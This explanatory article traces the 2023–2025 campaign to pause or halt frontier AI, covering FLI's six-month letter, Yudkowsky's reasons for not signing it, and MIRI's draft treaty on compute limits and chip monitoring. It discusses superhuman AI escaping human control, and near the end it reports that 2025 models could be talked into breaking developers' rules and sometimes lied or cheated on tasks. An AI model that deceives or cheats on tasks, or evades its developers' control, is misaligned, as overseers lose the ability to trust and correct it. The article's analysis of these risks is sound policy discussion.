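# MIRI and the movement to pause frontier AI, 2023–2025

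## The organisations and what each of them asked for

The movement to pause frontier AI is a loose group of nonprofits, researchers and volunteers who, from 2023 onwards, asked governments and companies to slow, suspend or ban the development of the most capable artificial intelligence. They fear that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. Their demands vary widely. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in March 2023 by asking for a six-month pause. Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) asked only that the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. PauseAI wants a pause until developers can prove their systems safe, and ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the five, wants a "halt", its term for an indefinite,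 worldwide stop to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, enforced by governments.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In March 2023 the best known was GPT-4, a language model that the American company OpenAI had just released. Developers train such a model by feeding text and other data to a very large network of adjustable numbers, which computers adjust repeatedly until the network's output improves, rather than by programming its behaviour line by line. This computation is called a training run. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Compute means the computing power used to train or run a model, and also the hardware that supplies it.

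Compute matters to campaigners because nobody can directly gauge how powerful a model will be before it exists. When people asked the Future of Life Institute (FLI) what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, its staff answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the model's power. A pause could therefore cover every run above some threshold. It would directly bind few people, since FLI's staff said only "a very small pool of actors" could train anything larger than GPT-4.

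Superintelligence has no single agreed definition. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and most of the debate uses the word in roughly that sense. ControlAI defines it by power, as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. MIRI often writes of "smarter-than-human" AI, a looser phrase that doesn't specify how much smarter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something less than superintelligence. FLI's staff used AGI to mean systems that can compete with the best humans at almost any task.

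Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. The problem arises because developers train a network by rewarding good output, not by writing aims into it, and they cannot yet identify its aims from the trained network's weights with any confidence. Unintended aims in a weak system are a nuisance that the developer can correct, but the people in this movement worry about a system capable enough to resist correction.

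### Five organisations

MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. For most of its history its staff worked on the theory and engineering of alignment, but since 2023 they have focused mainly on persuading policymakers and the public. MIRI is small compared with the industry it wants to stop. It reported in an update at the end of 2024 that it had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023.

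FLI has the widest remit. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, and the MIT professor Max Tegmark founded it in 2014 with Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to the EA Forum's entry on FLI. It lobbies governments, educates the public and makes grants. Its *Our mission* lists nuclear war and militarised AI as concerns alongside advanced AI. FLI regularly used open letters well before 2023, and its *FLI Open Letters* lists earlier ones on AI research priorities, autonomous weapons and a United Nations ban on nuclear weapons.

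The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022. It mainly does AI safety research and supports other researchers in the field. According to its *About us* page, it provides a computing cluster for about twenty research labs, along with fellowships and courses. It also advises policymakers and AI companies.

PauseAI is a volunteer protest movement with national chapters. According to its *About Us* page, it began in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold because of the risk from AI and organised a first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its members want frontier development to stop until someone can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control.

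ControlAI, which focuses on persuading lawmakers, formed in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its first campaign, described in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, tried to keep governments from endorsing the AI companies' own safety policies at the summit. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, its founder, Miotti (2026), sums up the group's method as meeting everyone relevant in the democratic process, telling them about the extinction risk and asking them to act. The group had fewer than fifteen staff.

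### How MIRI came to ask for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, nearly the opposite of what it later asked for. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so delay would do some harm and little good. When Yudkowsky examined this assumption, he decided that he had been completely wrong. He concluded that an AI could be far more intelligent than any human and still have aims that are bad for humans, so someone would have to solve the problem of its aims separately. Around 2003 MIRI turned to that problem, which it then called "Friendly AI" and the field now calls alignment.

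Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, told the rest of this history in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly tried to build communities of people who would think carefully about such risks. In 2013 it moved to Agent Foundations, theoretical work on how an idealised reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, because it believed such a theory was needed before anyone could specify a safe mind. It also tried to help an alignment field grow outside MIRI. In 2017 its focus shifted to a more engineering-heavy research programme.

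In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI had no new plan ready and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for one, while supporting its existing research on a smaller scale, arguing with other people in the field and writing long, bleak accounts of its views. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

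By the start of 2023 MIRI had lost faith in its own research but had not yet put its hopes in governments. Bourgon says the difficulties of agreeing and enforcing a worldwide stop were so obvious that MIRI had until then placed much more hope in a technical solution, even though no one had made much progress on one. Two changes then led MIRI to place more hope in a worldwide stop than in a technical solution.

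MIRI's leaders became even less hopeful about technical work. They thought that aligning a smarter-than-human system required far more understanding than anyone had, and that most researchers in the field were working on questions that didn't address the main difficulty. Meanwhile, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some staff more than they had expected, which suggested that few or no further inventions might be needed to produce something dangerous. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, raised by one person's answer of 52.

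People outside the field also began to listen. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he published an article in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI's staff had expected much less sympathy from general readers. Then Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended one of the US Senate's forums on AI that year. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking everyone present for their probability of doom, and senators took notes, which nobody at MIRI would have predicted in January. The movement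 described these changes as a shift in the Overton window, the range of policies that people can discuss in mainstream politics without seeming absurd.

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts of this kind seemed very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed less likely still. MIRI therefore made policy the first priority of its new strategy. It aimed to raise the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until human understanding had changed drastically and governments could keep such systems out of malicious or careless hands. If governments would not go that far yet, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. Communications work supported the policy aim, and research continued at a lower priority.

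At least one member of MIRI's staff openly dissented from the decision. In a note MIRI published with the strategy, Lisa Thiergart accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research remained MIRI's real advantage in the longer run. She expected more from technical arguments aimed at government advisers and company decision-makers than from regulation in the next one to three years.

By the spring of 2024 MIRI had put its objective more bluntly. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it believed nothing less would prevent catastrophe. It had only two people in communications at the start of that year and had hired three more by the end of April, according to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. Howe also reports that his colleagues agreed on the need for a global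 halt but disagreed, more than he had expected, about which audience to address and how persuasion would lead to policy. MIRI ended 2024 with about $16 million in reserve, enough for roughly two years, but its managers did not know how many of the donors who had funded mathematics would also fund advocacy.

### The main calls in order

The public calls came mainly in the spring of 2023 and the autumn of 2025. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI dates it to 22 March, but Yudkowsky, in an article of 29 March, treats it as published that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the sentence that the company heads signed. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. FLI's superintelligence statement came next. FLI's website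 dates it 22 September, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shows that the public launch was a month later. In November MIRI's technical governance team published a draft international agreement.

| Date | Organiser | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | All AI labs should pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. |
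| 29 March 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, in TIME | Governments should impose an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs and enforce it. |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | The world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. |
| January 2024 | MIRI | Major governments should agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least build an off switch. |
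| May 2024 | PauseAI, with protests in thirteen countries | Frontier AI development should pause until it is provably safe and under democratic control. |
| 29 May 2024 | MIRI | The major powers should shut down frontier AI development worldwide. |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, in their book | No one anywhere should build superintelligence under present conditions. |
| 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. |
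| November 2025 | MIRI's technical governance team | States should adopt an international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence. |

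## The six-month pause letter and why Yudkowsky did not sign it

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter is about a page and a half long, and only three of its sentences set out the pause.

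### What FLI asked for

FLI addressed its letter to "all AI labs", but in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted at most four organisations that could train a system above GPT-4's level within six months. According to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*, FLI was mainly aiming at OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, which had brought language models to many millions of people within weeks.

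FLI did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter. Its staff later suggested a computation threshold but gave no figure. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could only have estimated where such a limit would fall.

The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, a minimum with no end date. FLI's staff left out "at least" in the FAQ and described a pause "for 6 months". Most of the public argument treated six months as the full demand.

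FLI also wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that FLI had not explained how verification would work. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but it did not specify which governments, under what law or for how long. Some of the letter's defenders overlooked this fallback. Mowshowitz, for example, wrote that nobody was suggesting political enforcement of this first step.

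During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI cited the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but those principles set the much weaker requirement that a system pose no unreasonable safety risk. Researchers would also use the pause to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable.

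FLI asked policymakers for new AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing hardware, and watermarks to help people tell synthetic material from real. It also asked for auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption from AI. Two weeks after the press reported the letter, FLI published a separate paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

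The FAQ says that under FLI's proposed pause, AI research in general could continue and companies could keep selling the systems they had already released. In the letter, FLI called the pause "merely a stepping back" from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models. It also named precedents for stopping a technology, including human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more transmissible or more dangerous.

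FLI gave several quite different reasons for a pause. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away fulfilling jobs, or eventually outnumber and replace humans. Mowshowitz supported the letter but regretted this mixture, because job losses and human extinction call for different responses. He thought FLI had combined them on purpose, since a pause in training would be a useful start on either problem.

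### Who signed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts 31,810 signatures on its website. The Decoder found 1,125 on the early list. Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed along with Russell and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were the most famous business signatories. Two heads of smaller AI companies also signed, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, as did the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang. Few signatories worked at the companies FLI most wanted to stop. The Decoder counted three researchers from Google's DeepMind, one Google developer and nobody from OpenAI.

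The early list of signatories was unreliable. Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and people maliciously added names that did not belong. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the signatories at the top of the list. The leak may also have contributed to the confusion over the letter's date. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the institute Bengio founded, supports the later date because it dates his signature to 29 March, the day of the first press reports.

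At least one senior member of MIRI, Nate Soares, seems to have signed the letter. Mowshowitz reported within days that Soares signed because he considered it a step in the right direction, although he thought it did not go far enough and agreed more with Yudkowsky's article. The blogger Scott Alexander also named Soares as a signatory in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2023* (2023). Neither account establishes whether other MIRI staff signed. If both are right about Soares, MIRI had no common position against the letter, and he and Yudkowsky made opposite decisions about it despite holding much the same view of the danger.

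### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter. He did not sign because he thought FLI had understated the danger and asked for too little to deal with it.

FLI's letter opened by discussing AI with "human-competitive" intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the important question was what would happen after AI became smarter than people. He argued that nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lay, and that a lab might cross one without noticing. If he was right, FLI's threshold reflected the state of the technology in March 2023 and had no known relation to the point at which AI would become lethal.

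Yudkowsky expected that a superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. In his view, developers did not know how to make such a system care about people, and a system that did not care would use people and everything they depend on as raw material. He compared humans fighting it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. He thought survival was possible in principle but would require precision, preparation and new scientific insights. OpenAI planned to have a future AI solve alignment, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all.

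The rest of his case depends heavily on this premise, and the TIME article supports it more by analogy than by evidence. FLI had also invited people who worried mainly about propaganda or lost jobs to sign, and they could reasonably expect six months of rule-making to help.

Yudkowsky noted that more than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it would not kill everyone, could easily take at least half as long. That would be thirty years, or sixty times the length of the proposed pause. He based this figure on analogy, and gave no breakdown of the work or particular reason why safety should take half as long as capability. But six months would be far too short even if the work took only five years.

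Yudkowsky also did not think that developers could learn to make superhuman intelligence safe by trial and error. Engineers in other fields study their failures and try again, but nobody would survive a failure with superhuman intelligence, so the work would have to be finished before the first critical attempt. He therefore gave little weight to partial progress. Safety protocols that made ordinary failures rarer would be welcome, but they would not show that a much more capable system was safe.

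These premises imply that six months would not be enough, but not that Yudkowsky should have withheld his signature. A person can support a small improvement while asking for a larger one, as Soares apparently did. One of Yudkowsky's two further reasons was that the pause was not part of any plan that ended in survival. He wrote that he would have backed such a plan if it had needed only a six-month moratorium, but that none existed.

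He also declined to sign because he wanted to be candid about the danger. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the risk, they often said that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and he thought these people deserved to know how bad the situation was, not to be told that a six-month pause would fix it. He called instead for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, which states would enforce by military action if necessary.

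Yudkowsky was describing what he thought survival required, and he did not claim that his proposal was more realistic than FLI's request. He had concluded separately that governments probably would not adopt it. In a note of 31 March he said that he did not expect anyone to do so, and that he expected everyone to die. Pointing out that FLI's demand was easier to meet therefore does not answer his argument.

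### Whether a short pause could have led to a longer one

FLI's staff agreed with Yudkowsky that six months was not enough. They wrote in the FAQ that the measures they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and that the pause could help build the political will for them. The remaining dispute was whether a six-month pause would make a longer one more likely.

Mowshowitz made the best contemporary case that a six-month pause would help, though he expected its direct effect to be close to nothing. OpenAI and Google could spend the six months collecting data, refining their techniques and improving their existing models. They could then train the next model with nearly six months' more knowledge and end up about where they would have been anyway. But he thought the greatest obstacle to coordination is usually each party's belief that the others will not cooperate, and a pause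 that the labs kept would weaken that belief. It would also establish training as the point to control, which he thought much easier than controlling what people do with a finished model.

FLI pointed to a precedent in genetics. In the 1970s scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because of possible hazards. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for the rest. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop voluntarily and use the time well. But it is weak evidence that a short pause grows into a long one, because the halt ended once the rules were ready. The precedent fits FLI's hope for shared protocols within months much better than Yudkowsky's expectation that the work would take decades.

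*The aliens have landed, and we created them*, a 2023 BusinessWorld column, compares the pause to arms control. The Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear research under international control, and an arms race followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 limited the number of nuclear states but did not abolish the weapons. The Soviets continued their biological weapons program after the convention against such weapons came into force in 1975. The columnist therefore doubted that a six-month pause would do much if AI was as dangerous as Yudkowsky said. The same history is at least as strong an argument against a permanent worldwide ban, which would have to succeed fully where those treaties succeeded only partly. It also shows that states can limit a dangerous technology for decades without stopping it altogether.

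The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why FLI had chosen six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume. Mowshowitz replied that six weeks was too short to accomplish anything and that nobody would agree to six years. He would have let training resume after robust checks showed that the existential risk was acceptably small.

FLI's text leaves the answer unclear. Elsewhere in the letter, FLI wrote that labs should develop powerful systems only when "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Read strictly, this condition could extend the pause for years, and Mowshowitz worried that it came close to a ban that FLI had not openly asked for. But FLI named nobody to judge whether a lab had met the condition. After six months, each lab would have decided for itself under the same competitive pressure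 that had created the race, so restarting would have been the default in practice, even though the words "at least" allowed a longer pause.

Yudkowsky's proposal reversed that default, since an indefinite moratorium stays in force until someone makes the case for lifting it. The economist Robin Hanson, who opposed the letter and saw little risk from AGI, made a similar point that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety.

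The pause's short length did have one clear advantage for FLI. When critics said that other countries would catch up, its staff replied that six months was too short for that. But six months was also too short for the work that FLI wanted done. A longer pause would have needed a better answer about foreign rivals. Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide agreement was more consistent on this point than FLI's request, though far harder to achieve.

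Scott Alexander thought the vagueness was probably deliberate. People with very different objections to the pace of AI could all sign, because "a six-month pause" committed them to little more than the view that something should be done. He wanted ten or twenty years of slow progress with heavy investment in alignment, but by April he had begun to worry that governments might make the opposite mistake and ban AI permanently. A letter calling for a longer or permanent pause would have forced people like him to decide whether they supported one.

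### Other objections and FLI's answers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event on 13 April that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He also said he really agreed with parts of its thrust, according to Business Insider. His complaint was fair in that neither the letter nor the FAQ put a figure on the threshold, although FLI had published its policy paper the day before. Lack of detail was evidently not a decisive objection for him, because in May he signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement, which Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) described as hardly more nuanced.

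Bill Gates told Reuters in early April that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the challenges. FLI had asked all the key actors to pause together, and its staff argued in the FAQ that a public commitment by every lab would ease the competitive pressure on each. They believed the companies would welcome a pause on those terms. This answers Gates's objection only if every lab agrees, and FLI could not make them agree.

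The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who called the moratorium a terrible idea, pointed to the same weakness. He said only governments could realistically enforce a moratorium, and argued that they should not halt emerging technologies they do not understand. FLI's fallback clause shows that it was ready to rely on governments, but it did not explain in its FAQ how officials would acquire the necessary competence in a few months.

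Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling that would have no real effect. Within days, however, UNESCO used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles, and FLI said it had added to wider momentum for action. None of this paused AI development, and UNESCO has no authority over the labs.

Other critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong things. Emily Bender, a linguist whose research FLI had cited in the letter, said that the harms came from concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural world, and had never come from AI being too powerful. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that the letter fed the hype around AI and would probably benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. FLI's staff replied that they took present harms seriously too, and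 that people could work on both kinds of risk. Some journalists were more sympathetic. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* heavily discounted Musk's opinions but found the signatories' collective argument persuasive, and considered a brief pause a minor request.

### What the companies did

No major lab agreed to pause, but OpenAI seems to have followed the letter's central request for part of the period. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and in June that it still was not, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI could reverse this scheduling decision at any time, and nobody outside the company could verify it. The episode also supports Mowshowitz's view that a break in training would change little by itself, since OpenAI had already begun connecting GPT-4 to other software through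 plug-ins.

Google was developing Gemini, its next large model, during the same months. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, incorporated the company X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, before FLI released the letter. By mid-April he had secured thousands of processors for the company and was recruiting engineers from leading labs.

A year later, Aguirre (2024) assessed the results for FLI in *The Pause Letter*. He wrote that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure for still larger systems. Governments had done more. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. These measures resemble parts of FLI's list, but Aguirre did not show that the letter had caused them, and he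 conceded that the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. He concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. In 2023 FLI had asked governments to step in if the labs failed to act, whereas Yudkowsky had called from the start for people outside the industry to intervene.

Support inside the labs came much later and for a different request. TheZvi recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for the ability to control the pace of frontier development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

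## The indefinite worldwide halt that MIRI asks for

Yudkowsky brought the demand for an indefinite worldwide halt to a wide audience in March 2023, in an article explaining why he had not signed FLI's letter. MIRI has restated the demand several times since. The later versions are far more detailed and differ on what has to stop.

### Versions of the demand, 2023 to 2025

In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on new large training runs that would bind governments and armed forces as well as companies. States would shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the processors used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms let developers do more with less. He didn't give a figure for the cap or name a body to set it.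 If a country outside the agreement started building a cluster, other states should be ready to bomb the cluster. The only exemption he considered was for systems that learned only biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and couldn't talk or plan, but he would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

In January 2024 MIRI adopted the demand as its own policy objective, calling for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon referred readers to the TIME article for the minimum governments would have to do. By May MIRI had broadened the wording to shutting down "the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". A frontier system can fall well short of human ability, so the May version, read literally, covers work that the January version would allow. MIRI thinks nobody can tell in advance which frontier system will be the dangerous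 one, so the difference matters less than it seems to.

Both documents also contain a smaller request, the off switch. MIRI defined this as international controls on compute sufficient to halt any dangerous AI development, with streamlined procedures for using them, and asked governments and AI labs to prepare it. A government that doubts the danger could agree to an off switch without agreeing to use it. Bourgon thought such groundwork might be valuable if a serious but survivable AI disaster later alarmed policymakers. But the off switch is a smaller request only politically, because officials would first have to know where the world's AI chips were and what they were being used for, which is most of the practical work of a halt.

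In May 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda built around this idea. They compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the one they favoured, governments build an off switch and later use it for a coordinated halt. The alternatives were that the United States runs a national project and tries to control AI development everywhere, that governments leave the companies largely alone, and that rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher thought all three alternatives carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

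In the last part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to gather the computing power that could train or run more capable AI into places that several countries would monitor together. As a cautious limit, they suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They also wanted to make it illegal to publish research into more efficient AI techniques, to stop algorithms from improving. The TIME list had contained no ban on research, and Yudkowsky had planned instead to keep lowering its cap on computing power as algorithms improved.

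### The draft agreement

Two months later, four members of the technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains fifteen articles with a commentary and a list of precedents, mostly from arms control. Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses and admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They later published a sixteen-page version under the same title in the IASEAI conference proceedings (Scher and colleagues, 2026).

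The treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition. The treaty therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Developers need no approval and face no monitoring. |
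| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developers report their code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site. |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | States ban the run, unless it falls under an exemption for work such as medicine, self-driving vehicles or safety tests. |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | States ban the run. |

These limits are low. GPT-4, which FLI had used as its reference point, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, so the ban would start at less than a tenth of the computation used to train it. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Governments could not recall the models that developers had released for anyone to download, so the drafters set a separate limit on further training. People could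 keep using existing versions of services like ChatGPT.

The drafters would enforce the limits mainly through hardware, because chips are much easier to find than software. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into a facility that inspectors could visit. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to the equipment of a well-funded university lab. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a cluster just below the limit could not easily carry out a banned run.

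Inspectors would also monitor the factories. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. To check what the chips were doing, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model needed much faster connections than running a finished one, so a cluster with slow cables could answer users' questions but not train a new system. If inspectors could not verify how a facility was using its chips, the owner would have to turn them off.

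The weakest part of this scheme is the search for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, but their treaty applies to clusters of 16 or more. To find the smaller ones, they would use sales records, compulsory reporting, police work and rewards of asylum for whistleblowers. Someone might still link several hidden clusters, and they list research into that kind of distributed training among the things to restrict.

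The restrictions on research are the most unusual part of the treaty. Besides distributed training, they cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. An international office would classify each kind of restricted research as "controlled", which scientists could continue under monitoring, or "banned". States would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Applied work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

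To enforce this, inspectors would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them are essential to frontier work. They concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. They also concede a legal problem in the United States. Their main precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that law is constitutional.

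### How fast the ceiling would have to fall

A calculation explains why MIRI went from a falling cap on computation to a ban on research. Suppose the cap starts at C0 and algorithms become g times more efficient each year. A developer can then reach the same capability with 1/g as much computation as the year before, so to keep capability constant, governments have to lower the cap to C0/g^t after t years.

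Scher and colleagues take the value of g from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed to reach a given capability level had fallen about threefold each year. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP and compares that rate with a hypothetical one twice as high.

| Years after the start | Cap if g = 3 | Cap if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
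| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 |

After three years at the historical rate, governments would have to ban training runs 27 times smaller than those they banned at first. At the higher rate, the runs would be 216 times smaller, and within four years the cap would fall below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

The limit on unmonitored hardware has to shrink in the same proportion. A 27-fold cut would reduce it from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one chip. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so at a threefold yearly gain the limit would fall to a single home computer after roughly four years. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

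They would ban research to avoid having to keep lowering the cap. If the ban worked perfectly, g would be 1 and the cap could stay where it was. Even a partly effective ban would help a great deal. If efficiency still grew by half each year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would only have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 in three years. The formula assumes smooth progress, but progress is often uneven. Ho and colleagues credit one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold efficiency gain, equal to about two years of average progress. A fixed schedule of yearly cuts would fall behind after an invention like that. The drafters set their training ban at 10^24 FLOP, below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly to leave room for such surprises.

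### The argument that nothing less is enough

MIRI's case starts from the claim that developers do not know how to align a superintelligence and will not learn in time. Scher and colleagues point out that users could easily talk the models of 2025 into breaking their developers' rules, and that the models sometimes lied or cheated on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. They infer that the much harder problems of a superhuman system are well out of reach. These failures are good evidence that developers do not fully control what they build, but they don't show by themselves that a more capable system would kill everyone. That conclusion also depends on MIRI's theory of how such a system would behave.

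Critics have attacked the theory as untestable. One reader of MIRI's communications strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and thought that several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless there was a global pause. The reader complained that MIRI argued by analogy and rarely predicted anything that people could check before the disaster. Yudkowsky usually replies that the end of a process is easier to predict than the steps on the way. Another commenter defended this by comparing it to climate science, where people can say something about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. Someone else pointed out that a climate scientist with a forecast for 2100 nearly always has one for 2040 too.

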